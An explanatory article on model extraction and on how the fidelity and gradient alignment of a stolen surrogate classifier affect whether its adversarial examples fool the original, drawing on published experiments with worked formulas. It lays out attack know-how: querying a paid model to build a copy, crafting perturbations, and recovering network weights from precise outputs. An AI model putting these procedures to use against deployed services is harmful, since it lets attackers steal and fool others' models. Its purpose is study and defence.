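# How a copied model's fidelity and architecture affect whether its adversarial examples fool the original

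## What is a stolen copy, and how is it used to attack the original?

A stolen copy of a machine-learning model is a second model that an outsider trains to imitate the first, using only the first model's answers. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep it on their own servers and charge customers for each query they submit. A customer can save the answers and train another model on the pairs of inputs and answers. Researchers call this model extraction, or model stealing. They call the original model the victim and the attacker's copy the surrogate. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers on these attacks and the defences against them, lists "substitute", "knockoff", "copycat", "student" and "clone" as other names for the surrogate.

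Some attackers want the copy so they can avoid paying for the original. Others want it because they can see every number inside it and use those numbers to work out which small changes to an input will make the copy err. They hope the same changes will make the original err too.

### Classifiers, gradients and adversarial examples

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might assign an image of a handwritten digit to one of the ten digits. A neural-network classifier computes a probability for each class and picks the most probable one. Some services return the probabilities (a soft label), while others return only the chosen class (a hard label).

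During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to lower a loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input describes how the loss would change if the weights stayed fixed and the input changed. It is a list with one number per pixel, showing whether the loss rises or falls as that pixel gets brighter, and how fast. Someone who has the weights can compute this gradient in a single pass through the network, but a customer who receives only the model's answers cannot.

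An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a very cheap way of making one, the fast gradient sign method. It moves every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

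Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ its true class, $J$ the loss and $\nabla_x J$ the gradient. The perturbation size $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the largest change the attacker allows to any one pixel.

Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If the image has $n$ pixels and the weights have an average magnitude of $m$, then moving each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by $\varepsilon m n$. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. With $m = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the total shifts by 3.92, although each pixel moves by only a tenth of its range. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear to be vulnerable in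 the same way. On MNIST, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 made one type of neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

A single step is crude, since the gradient changes as the input moves. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many small steps instead and recomputed the gradient at each:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{\, x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_k, y)\big) \big\}$$

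The step size is $\alpha$, and the clipping operation keeps each pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value and inside the valid range. On images with pixel values from 0 to 255, they set $\alpha$ to 1 and took 20 steps for an $\varepsilon$ of 16. To target a particular wrong class, the attacker replaces $y$ with that class and changes the plus sign to a minus, so that each step lowers the loss for that class.

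The iterated method almost always fools the model that supplies the gradients, but it can fool a different model less often than the one-step method does. In the benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 photographs using the gradients of one network, ResNet-50, and then tested them on others, including an older network called VGG-16. (Neither is a copy of the other.) With the one-step method, ResNet-50 misclassified 49.2% of the altered images and VGG-16 misclassified 54.6%. With the iterated method, ResNet-50 misclassified 99.6% and VGG-16 misclassified 36.5%.

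### The attack from first query to last

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, were the first to demonstrate the whole attack in practice against remotely hosted classifiers. Their attacker knows what kind of input the victim accepts and which classes it can return, but does not know its architecture (the number, type and size of its layers), its weights or its training data. The attacker receives only hard labels from the victim.

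1. The attacker collects a small set of inputs of the right kind, submits them to the victim and records the label that comes back for each.
2. The attacker chooses an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images, and trains a surrogate on the recorded pairs. The surrogate's own gradients then suggest further inputs to send to the victim, and the attacker retrains on the larger set. This goes on for several rounds.
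3. Holding the surrogate's weights, the attacker computes its gradients and crafts adversarial examples by a method such as those above.
4. The attacker submits the finished examples to the victim.

The third step does not involve the victim. The fourth step works only if the examples transfer, meaning that inputs made to fool the surrogate also fool the victim. Papernot and his co-authors expected this because the two models would have similar decision boundaries, and they observed that the surrogates' gradients correlated with the victim's.

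An attacker can search for adversarial examples without a surrogate by sending the victim one variant after another. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, estimate that this takes thousands of queries for each example with a small perturbation. Building a surrogate takes queries only once, and the attacker can then use it to make any number of examples.

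To obtain a victim model they could not inspect, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST training images to MetaMind, an online service that chose and trained a network automatically. After 36 hours, it provided a classifier with 94.97% accuracy but no details of its design. Starting with 150 digits from the MNIST test set, the researchers trained a surrogate that reached 81.20% accuracy after six rounds of added queries. They then used the surrogate to alter all 10,000 test images by the one-step method with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3, and the MetaMind classifier misclassified 84.24% of them. To test whether the attack depended on starting with MNIST images, which resemble the victim's training data, the team repeated it with 100 digits they wrote by hand on a laptop trackpad. That surrogate reached only 67.00% accuracy, yet MetaMind's classifier misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial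 examples made with it.

The researchers used a logistic regression, a simple model with no hidden layers, as the surrogate to attack classifiers trained by Amazon and Google on the same digits, with a limit of 800 queries. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the altered images and Google's 88.94%. Amazon's figure is partly explained by the fact that its classifier was also a logistic regression, according to the service's documentation, and such shallow models are easy to fool. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) extended the attack to more pairings of surrogate and victim, including support vector machines and decision trees.

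Digits are an easy target, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 is large. It corresponds to about 76 of the 255 steps between black and white, a change that would be obvious in a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues had defended perturbations nearly as large on the ground that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, and that people can still read the result. The researchers also tried a harder task, color images of 43 German traffic signs, with a victim trained on their own machine. The victim misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03% of the examples at the same nominal $\varepsilon$, depending on the surrogate. The least accurate surrogate, at 60.12% against 71.42% for the other two, produced examples that fooled the victim at least as often as theirs did.

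The same paper shows that testing a defense only by attacking it directly can make it look stronger than it is. In adversarial training, the owner adds adversarial examples to the model's training data to teach it to classify them correctly. Papernot and his co-authors trained a digit classifier this way with examples of size 0.15 and then attacked it with examples of size 0.3. Examples computed from the victim's own gradients fooled it 10.12% of the time, while examples computed from a surrogate fooled it 38.54% of the time. The training had flattened the victim's gradients near ordinary inputs without removing the weakness, and the surrogate, which had no such training, still had gradients useful for an attack. When the researchers trained the victim with examples of size 0.3, the surrogate's success rate at that size fell to 1.31%.

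### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

A surrogate that reads only two digits in three correctly, and still misleads its victim almost four times in five, is plainly not a good digit reader. It may be a good copy in some other sense. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, supplied the vocabulary for saying in which. Write $S(x)$ for the label that the surrogate gives to input $x$ and $V(x)$ for the victim's label. Accuracy compares the surrogate with the truth, and fidelity compares it with the victim:

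$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr\big[S(x) = y\big], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[S(x) = V(x)\big]$$

The subscript $D$ is the distribution the inputs come from. A fidelity figure means little unless this distribution is specified, because two models may agree on nearly all ordinary photographs but on far fewer altered ones. Jagielski et al. allow for other measures of similarity, but they use label agreement, as do most papers that report "agreement".

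Accuracy and fidelity can differ on inputs the victim gets wrong. For example, a victim might label 90 of 100 test inputs correctly. Copy A is right on those 90 and on 5 of the victim's 10 errors, and it gives a different wrong label on the other 5. Its accuracy is 95% and its fidelity is 90%. Copy B is right on 88 of the victim's 90, repeats 9 of the victim's 10 errors exactly, and gives a different wrong label on the tenth. Its accuracy is 88% and its fidelity is 97%. A thief who wants a working product would prefer A, while someone preparing an attack has reason to prefer B. Jagielski and his co-authors claim that higher fidelity makes the attack more effective because more adversarial examples transfer. This does not follow from the definition of fidelity, so it needs separate evidence.

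The accuracies of the surrogate and the victim limit how high or low fidelity can be. Fidelity cannot exceed 100% minus the gap between the two accuracies, because the models must disagree wherever exactly one of them is right. It also cannot fall below the sum of the accuracies minus 100%, because both models must be right on at least that share of inputs. The first MetaMind surrogate had 81.20% accuracy against the victim's 94.97%, so its fidelity on digits like those in the test set must have been between roughly 76% and 86%. For the trackpad surrogate, the range is roughly 62% to 72%. These limits are approximate because the two accuracies come from different sets of held-out images, but neither surrogate was a close copy of the victim, even on unaltered digits.

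Functional equivalence is at the far end of the scale. A functionally equivalent surrogate gives the same output as the victim on every possible input, including meaningless ones. Their weights can still differ. For example, doubling the weights into a common type of neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's behavior unchanged, so no number of queries could distinguish the two versions. Any adversarial example that fools a functionally equivalent surrogate also fools the victim.

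An exact copy is generally out of reach. Jagielski and colleagues construct small two-layer networks that return zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs, so an attacker may have to try nearly every input before finding one with a nonzero output. If each input feature can take $p$ values, a network of width $3k$ can require on the order of $p^k$ queries. With 8-bit pixels ($p = 256$) and $k = 4$, that is over four billion. This construction is a worst case, and they recovered ordinary two-layer networks directly when the victim returned very precise numerical outputs. Surrogates trained on labels fall short of 100% fidelity, which is measured on a particular set of inputs.

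### How to count a transfer

A transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that also fool the victim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the victim returns the wrong label the attacker chose. Targeted transfer is harder, so targeted and untargeted rates should never be compared as if they measured the same thing.

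The transfer rate also depends on the denominator. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images, 800 of them fool the surrogate, and 600 of those 800 also fool the victim. Dividing the 600 by all 1,000 images gives a transfer rate of 60%, while dividing by the 800 that fooled the surrogate gives 75%. Both calculations are common. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines "fooling rate" both ways within a few paragraphs, first as the percentage of images that the victim misclassifies and then as a fraction of those that fooled the surrogate.

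In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained two networks of the same design, Inception v3, from different random starting points. They made adversarial examples from 1,000 photographs on the first network, with an $\varepsilon$ of 16 out of 255, and tried them on the second. In all the results, any wrong label counts as a success, even for the method that aimed at a specific class.

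| Method used on the first network | Second network's errors, among examples that fooled the first | Second network's errors, among all 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 56% | 52% |
| Iterated | 46% | 51% |
| Iterated, aimed at the least likely class | 13% | 32% |

The gap between the two figures in the last row comes from photographs that the networks misread even before they were altered. Dropping the failed attacks should have made little difference, because the aimed method fooled the first network almost every time. An Inception v3 network classifies about 78% of the unaltered photographs correctly. For the first column, Kurakin and his co-authors kept only examples whose original the first network had classified correctly, and 13% of 78 is about 10 in every 100. If the second network also misread most of the other 22, the total comes to about the observed 32. On that estimate,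 about two-thirds of the apparent successes were not caused by the attack.

Both figures are reasonable. The first column describes an attacker who owns a surrogate, can test each example on it without querying the victim, and submits only those that work. The second describes someone who alters every available image and wants as many errors as possible. A rate that includes the victim's ordinary mistakes is awkward for comparing surrogates, though, because a less accurate victim will seem easier to fool. The rates in Papernot and colleagues include these mistakes, but they can have added only a little to the 84.24%, because the MetaMind victim was wrong on only about 5% of unaltered digits.

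Recent papers tend to be stricter about which examples count toward the transfer rate, but they do not agree on one rule. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines the rate as a conditional probability, so an example enters the denominator only if both models classified the original correctly and the altered version fooled the surrogate. The paper's reason is that a joint probability would mix in the accuracy of both models and the strength of the attack on the surrogate. For detectors of faked images, *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) keeps every image that the victim classified correctly, whether or not the attack worked on the surrogate. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues divides by all the adversarial examples. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 attacks on models that the attacker cannot inspect, found that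 the usual evaluation implicitly assumes correctly labeled inputs, which is a reason to check how each paper filters its examples before citing its percentages.

### Why the size of the perturbation matters

Larger changes to the input fool more models. Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit classifier they had trained themselves and recorded a transfer rate of 22.35% at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 and 85.22% at 0.5, using the same kind of surrogate. Surrogates can therefore be compared fairly only at the same $\varepsilon$. Raising $\varepsilon$ can also increase transfer when the examples already fool the surrogate. When Kurakin and colleagues raised it from 8 to 16, the number of examples that fooled the surrogate grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled a second network grew by more than 20%.

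Even equal values of $\varepsilon$ may not represent equally strong perturbations. Some papers state $\varepsilon$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and others on a scale from 0 to 255, and the 0.3 in the MetaMind experiment is nearly five times the 16 out of 255 customary for photographs. The same $\varepsilon$ also has more effect on a larger input, by the $\varepsilon m n$ arithmetic, and the traffic-sign images had 3,072 values each, compared with 784 for a digit. The researchers had also rescaled the sign images by their standard deviation, so 0.3 there did not mean three-tenths of a pixel's range.

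If an attack alters an image too much, the original model's error no longer shows that it shares a weakness with the surrogate. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin and colleagues found that one-step perturbations of digital ImageNet photographs drove accuracy almost to zero as $\varepsilon$ approached 128 out of 255, but by then people could not recognize the pictures either. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) suspect a milder version of this problem at the customary 16 out of 255, where an untargeted attack may succeed because the noise degrades the image for every model rather than because the two models share a weakness. They recommend 4 out of 255 for untargeted tests. At 16, they recommend targeted tests, since general damage is unlikely to produce one specific wrong label. They consider targeted attacks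 at 4 out of 255 too strict for the main test, since these mostly transferred at close to 0%.

Maho and colleagues object to judging a surrogate by its success rate alone. Suppose the surrogate is robust, so that only large perturbations fool it, and the victim is weak. An attack that increases the perturbation until the surrogate errs will then fool the victim nearly every time, simply because the perturbation is so large. The high success rate is weak evidence that the surrogate provided a useful direction for the perturbation. They propose plotting success against the amount of distortion and comparing the curve with those of two other attacks on the same victim, one that uses the victim's own gradients and one that uses only queries. For one victim in their study, the gradient attack reached a 50% success rate at an average distortion of 0.19 per pixel, while the query attack needed 9.7.

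## Why would adversarial examples carry over from a copy to the original?

An attacker uses the surrogate's gradient to find a change to an input that makes the surrogate err. The attack succeeds only if the same change also makes the victim err. Papernot and colleagues had noticed that their surrogates' gradients correlated with the victim's. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) turned that observation into a formula.

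### A formula for small steps

Write $J_V$ for the victim's loss, $g_V$ for its gradient at the input $x$, and $g_S$ for the surrogate's gradient at the same input. For a small change $\delta$, the victim's loss is nearly linear in the change:

$$J_V(x + \delta) \approx J_V(x) + \delta \cdot g_V$$

The dot product multiplies each pixel's change by the victim's gradient at that pixel and adds up the results. The attacker does not know $g_V$, so the best available choice is the $\delta$ that raises the surrogate's loss fastest. Suppose the attacker limits the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes (the L2 norm, written $\|\cdot\|_2$). The best step of length $\varepsilon$ then points straight along $g_S$, and the victim's loss rises by

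$$\Delta J_V \approx \varepsilon \, \frac{g_S \cdot g_V}{\|g_S\|_2} = \varepsilon \, \|g_V\|_2 \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is the gradient alignment. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters.

An attacker with the victim's own gradients would raise the victim's loss by $\varepsilon \|g_V\|_2$. Alignment is therefore the fraction of that increase that an attack computed on the surrogate achieves. At an alignment of 0.5, the attacker needs a step twice as long to raise the loss by the same amount. If alignment is negative, the attack makes the victim more confident in the right answer.

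If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the best step on the surrogate is the fast gradient sign method, and the expression becomes

$$\Delta J_V \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{S,i}) \, g_{V,i} \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_i |g_{V,i}|$$

The right-hand side is the effect of a direct attack. Each pixel helps the transferred attack if the two gradients have the same sign there and weakens it if the signs differ, in proportion to the size of the victim's gradient at that pixel. If the signs agree on pixels that make up a share $a$ of the victim's total absolute gradient, the transferred attack achieves $2a - 1$ of the direct attack's effect. For example, $a = 0.6$ gives one-fifth of the effect. The attack can therefore transfer even if the surrogate's gradient magnitudes are quite wrong, provided the signs are right where the victim is most sensitive.

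Measured alignments are often low. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, and found an average alignment of 0.14 between a ResNet18 and a VGG16. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 pixel values would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.14 is well above chance. It was also enough for an attack. Untargeted examples made on ResNet18 fooled VGG16 42.3% of the time at an $\varepsilon$ of 4/255, 71.4% at 8/255 and 90.6% at 16/255. Undefended networks are so sensitive to a direct attack that a small fraction of its effect can suffice. (Both networks learned from the same photographs, and neither was a copy of the other.)

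### Gradient size, alignment and variability

The formula depends on $\varepsilon$, the size of the victim's gradient, and the alignment. Demontis and her colleagues added another factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss. This is the variance of the loss at a given adversarial example when the attacker retrains the surrogate many times on fresh samples of similar data, and it shows how much the example depends on the particular training set. A highly variable surrogate has bumps in its loss that other models lack, and an attack that climbs one of them may produce an example that fools only the surrogate.

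They tested all three quantities on a two-class problem, telling handwritten 8s from 9s in MNIST. In each of ten repetitions, they trained victims on 5,900 digits and surrogates on 5,900 different ones, then altered 1,000 test digits under an L2 limit. The surrogates learned from true labels and never queried the victim, so the experiment tests the formula but does not show how well adversarial examples from an extracted copy would fool the victim.

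The six kinds of classifier included linear models, small neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees). Each had a simple and a complex version, which differed mostly in regularization, a penalty that discourages large weights.

**Size of the victim's gradient.** In all five of the six kinds of classifier that the researchers could attack directly, the complex version had larger gradients and made more errors under attack at an L2 size of 1. The p-values were below 0.01, which means that the complex version did worse in every one of the ten repetitions. Gradient size did not reliably predict vulnerability across different kinds of classifier, though. The complex logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable.

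Across all pairings of surrogate and victim, when the two were better aligned on the unaltered test digits, the surrogate's perturbations were more similar to those computed on the victim itself. The transferred attack's error rate was also closer to that of the direct attack, as the formula predicts. Both correlations were statistically significant.

Surrogates with more variable losses produced adversarial examples that transferred less well on average. For all five kinds of model, the simple version was the better surrogate in every repetition. Cutting the surrogate's training data to a fifth of its size made little difference to the victims' error rates.

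The pattern also held for detecting malicious Android apps from 5,000 yes-or-no features, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to an app but remove none. For each kind of classifier, adversarial examples made on simple surrogates fooled the original more often than those made on complex ones in at least nine of the ten repetitions.

These are correlations among models that differ in several ways at once. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) offers something closer to a controlled test. The researchers trained eight pairs of small digit networks to have parallel Jacobians (the gradients of the outputs with respect to the input) and eight other pairs to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs.

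An attacker can make little direct use of this, because measuring the alignment or the victim's gradient requires the victim's weights. Of the three quantities, the attacker can measure and control only the surrogate's variability.

### Perfect fidelity without transfer

Fidelity appears nowhere in the formula. A two-dimensional example shows how far apart fidelity and transfer can be.

Suppose each input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. All the data lie on the line $x_2 = 0$, with $x_1$ spread evenly between −1 and 1. The victim computes the score $x_1 + 2x_2$ and labels the input "positive" if the score is above zero and "negative" otherwise. We assume its labels on the line are correct.

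One attacker's surrogate computes $x_1 - x_2$. On the line, both scores equal $x_1$, so the surrogate has 100% fidelity. Even a victim that returned its exact score would give this attacker no sign of a difference. The gradients of the two scores are $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -1)$, and their alignment is

$$\frac{1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot (-1)}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{2}} \approx -0.32$$

The attacker starts at the point $(1, 0)$ and takes an L2 step of 0.8 in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score fastest, arriving at about $(0.43, 0.57)$. The surrogate's score falls from 1 to −0.13, which flips its answer, while the victim's score rises from 1 to 1.57.

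Another attacker's surrogate computes $x_1 + 2x_2 + 0.5$. It disagrees with the victim wherever $x_1$ is between −0.5 and 0, a quarter of the data, so its fidelity is 75%. But its gradient is identical to the victim's, and a step of the same size flips both models' answers.

| Surrogate's score | Fidelity on the data | Alignment | Surrogate's score after the step | Victim's score after the step |
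|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 100% | −0.32 | −0.13 | 1.57 |
| $x_1 + 2x_2 + 0.5$ | 75% | 1 | −0.29 | −0.79 |

From any starting point on the line, a step computed on the perfect-fidelity surrogate moves the input further from the victim's boundary, so the transfer rate is 0% at every step size. The transfer rate is 100% with the 75%-fidelity surrogate and a step of 0.8. The result is the same if each coordinate's change is limited instead. From $(1, 0)$, the perfect-fidelity surrogate's step then raises the victim's score by $\varepsilon$, while the 75%-fidelity surrogate's step lowers it by $3\varepsilon$. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) makes the general point that an adversarial direction for one linear classifier need not be adversarial for another.

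High fidelity on a dataset means that the surrogate's outputs closely match the original's on that data. But whether adversarial examples transfer depends on both models' gradients, including in directions in which the data don't vary, and on their outputs for inputs the data don't cover.

Ordinary training would leave the surrogate's wrong weight on $x_2$ in place. In a linear model, training adjusts each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. Here that input is always zero, so the weight on $x_2$ keeps its initial value, which is usually random. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version of this for two-layer neural networks. If the data lie in a flat subspace, training the first layer does not change the part of its weights that points out of the subspace, and with high probability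 the network has a large gradient in those directions. More queries on the line would not correct the surrogate's weight either. A single query at $(0.5, -0.5)$ would reveal the difference, since the victim's score there is −0.5 and the surrogate's is 1.

Real images lie fairly close to a flat subspace, though not exactly in one. Melamed and her co-authors found that 153 directions account for 95% of the variance in MNIST images, which have 784 pixels each, and that 216 directions account for the same share in CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each.

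Even if the data vary a little in the remaining directions, two boundaries can agree on almost all of the data while being tilted very differently. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) analyzes a linear boundary that tilts toward a direction in which the data barely vary. In its example, the data follow a normal distribution, and the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance in the other. Two boundaries, one tilted by 10% of a right angle and the other by 90%, then disagree on only 0.2% of the data, although the angle between them is 72 degrees (an alignment of 0.31). If both boundaries tilt by 90% but in opposite directions, the same formula gives 99.6% fidelity and an alignment of −0.95.

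Fidelity would predict transfer if researchers measured it on the adversarial examples that fool the surrogate. With two classes, the share of these examples on which the victim and surrogate give the same label is exactly the transfer rate, since there is only one wrong label. With more classes, this share is a lower bound on the transfer rate, because the victim can also give a different wrong label from the surrogate's. Whether fidelity predicts transfer therefore depends on the distribution $D$ in its definition. In the example above, the first surrogate has 100% fidelity on the data and 0% on its own adversarial examples.

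Trained networks usually do better than this worst case, and *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) suggests why. It measured how far from data points, in several directions, each of two models changed its answer. The two models' boundaries were closer to each other than to the data point, so a step that crossed one was likely to cross the other. The paper found this for particular models, and neither high fidelity nor the formula guarantees it.

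### Where the linear approximation fails

The formula assumes that the victim's gradient stays the same along the whole step. In a deep network the gradient can change quickly. If $\sigma$ is the largest curvature of the victim's loss along the step, the linear estimate can be off by as much as $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma\varepsilon^2$. The predicted effect grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and the possible error in proportion to its square, so the estimate is safe only when $\varepsilon$ is well below

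$$\frac{2\,\|g_V\|_2 \cos\theta}{\sigma}$$

Poor alignment shortens this range as well as weakening the attack.

For many image networks, the linear account seems to hold only over a very short range. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) compared the gradient at a photograph with the gradients at random neighbors in which no pixel changed by more than 1/255. The average cosine was 0.64 for a standard ResNet-50 and 0.36 for Swin-B. A cosine of 0.36 means that an invisible change turned the gradient by almost 70 degrees, and attacks on photographs usually use an $\varepsilon$ sixteen times as large. Adversarially trained networks had cosines of 0.98 or more, so the linear account should fit them much better.

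The same researchers found a direct sign that alignment at the unaltered image can miss what matters for transfer. They studied a common trick in which the attacker randomly resizes the image at each step, and tested whether the resulting change in alignment distinguished the images for which the trick reversed the attack's outcome. The change did so for none of the eight pairings of surrogate and victim when measured at the unaltered image, but for all eight when averaged over the attack's ten steps, with a typical correlation of only 0.22.

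Zhang and colleagues measured how the effect of alignment on transfer weakens as steps get longer. They trained ResNet18 surrogates in many ways, used them to attack a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, and correlated each property of the surrogates with their transfer rates. They defined a smoother surrogate as one whose loss has lower curvature.

| Property of the surrogate | Correlation with transfer, $\varepsilon$ = 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
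|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment with the victim | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Smoothness | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 0.12 | −0.05 | −0.26 |

Alignment predicts transfer far better than smoothness does at the smallest $\varepsilon$, but only about as well at the largest. One would expect this if alignment describes the start of the path and smoothness determines how far that description holds. The surrogate's accuracy predicted transfer poorly at every $\varepsilon$, although all these surrogates were reasonably accurate.

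In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) saved surrogates at many points during training and reached a similar view. Alignment often stayed high after transfer had begun to decline, while curvature was higher in the finished models than at the point of best transfer. A regression on alignment, curvature and the surrogate's architecture explained 68% of the variation in the victims' accuracy under attack.

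Examples can also transfer between networks whose gradients seem unrelated. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that the gradients of five ImageNet networks were nearly orthogonal. Yet when photographs were altered by one long step along the gradient of one network, the surrogate, the others misclassified between 75% and 93% of them. The changes were large, with a root mean square of about 23 out of 255 per pixel. A more careful attack fooled the surrogate with changes below 2, but these transferred poorly.

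A nearly orthogonal gradient can still be useful, because the formula allows a long step to make up for a small cosine. But the formula becomes unreliable over a step this long. The researchers point instead to the decision boundaries, which lined up well even though the gradients at the starting point did not.

Boundaries may also line up less well as an attack moves away from natural images. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that different models partly agree near the data, but that an attack increasingly exploits quirks of the surrogate as it drifts away. That would help explain why the iterated method in the 2026 benchmark fooled ResNet-50 almost every time but did worse than a single step against VGG-16.

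According to the linear account's formula, a transferred attack can never work better than a direct attack of the same size. Two results contradict this. In one, Papernot and colleagues' adversarially trained digit classifier, which had flattened gradients, misclassified examples made on a surrogate almost four times as often as examples made from its own gradients.

The other case is the decision tree, which compares one input value at a time with a threshold. Its output is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and the formula predicts no effect. But Demontis and colleagues found that examples made on other models readily fooled random forests on the digit task. In one tree, a pixel value above 0.002 was enough to change the answer from 9 to 8, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

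### Why functional equivalence closes the gap

These complications don't matter if the surrogate is functionally equivalent to the victim. The two models then have the same gradient wherever one exists, so their alignment is 1. They also have the same boundaries everywhere, even far from the data. In the two-dimensional example, agreement on the whole plane would force the surrogate's weight on $x_2$ to be 2. This argument does not rely on small steps or a linear approximation.

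A surrogate does not have to match the victim over the whole input space for its adversarial examples to transfer. If the two models' two-class scores never differ by more than $\eta$ within the region the attacker is allowed to reach, any example that pushes the surrogate's score past the boundary by more than $\eta$ must also fool the victim. The models' gradients could still differ, because a small ripple in the score can change its slope greatly. The guarantee depends on agreement throughout the neighborhood of each input, which a test on ordinary inputs does not measure.

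## Does a more faithful copy produce examples that transfer better?

Jagielski and colleagues claimed that higher fidelity makes a transfer attack more effective, and one of their experiments supports this for near-exact copies. They recovered the weights of small image classifiers almost exactly, made adversarial examples on the recovered networks and tried them on the originals. The transfer rate was 100% at every network size they tested, from 50,000 to 400,000 parameters. The attack used 20 small steps, with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 for MNIST digits and 0.03 for CIFAR-10 photographs.

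The largest recovered MNIST networks agreed with the originals on 99.31% of test digits, and the copies' adversarial examples still transferred every time. But the researchers reported no transfer rates for less faithful copies of the same networks, so the result does not show how quickly transfer declines as fidelity falls.

### Recovering the weights instead of training a copy

The recovery method works on networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron multiplies the pixels by its weights, sums the results and adds a constant called the bias. It outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is therefore linear in the input except where a neuron switches on or off, which changes the slope abruptly. The attacker finds these changes in slope by querying points along a straight line through the input space, then examines them one at a time.

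Suppose a neuron computes $\max(0,\; 3x_1 - 6x_2 + b)$ and the next layer multiplies the result by 2. At the kink, where the neuron switches on or off, the slope of the network's output changes by 6 in the $x_1$ direction and by 12 in the $x_2$ direction, so the second weight must be twice the size of the first. If the attacker increases both inputs equally, the slope changes by 6. It would change by 18 if the weights had the same sign, so their signs must differ. The attacker cannot learn the overall scale of the weights but does not need it, because the next layer's weights can compensate. A few more queries show on which side of the kink the neuron is active. The attacker can then find the output layer by solving a set of linear equations.

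This attack depends on very precise outputs, because the attacker estimates a slope by subtracting the outputs at two nearly identical inputs, and rounding would erase the difference. Jagielski and colleagues assumed that the victim returns its raw class scores as 64-bit numbers, and they acknowledged that returning only labels, or slightly altering the probabilities, defeats the attack. It also takes many queries, about 600,000 for a network with 50,000 parameters and 4.8 million for one with 400,000.

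Even with precise answers, about one slope estimate in 10,000 was wrong, and a single wrong weight gave its neuron the wrong bias for every input. The researchers repaired this by keeping the recovered first-layer weights and training the remaining parameters as usual. In the worst case, the repair raised fidelity from 80% to 99.75%.

Deep networks add three obstacles. Kinks from every layer appear along the same line, and the attacker cannot easily tell which layer produced each one. The inputs to a deeper neuron are the outputs of other neurons, so the attacker cannot set them directly. Small errors in the first recovered layer also grow in each layer after it.

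### Training on the victim's answers

Attackers usually copy a deep network by training a surrogate on the victim's outputs. Jagielski and colleagues tested how faithful such a copy can be when the attacker knows almost everything about the victim's training. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and controlled both the random initial weights and the random order of the training images. They repeated each setting ten times.

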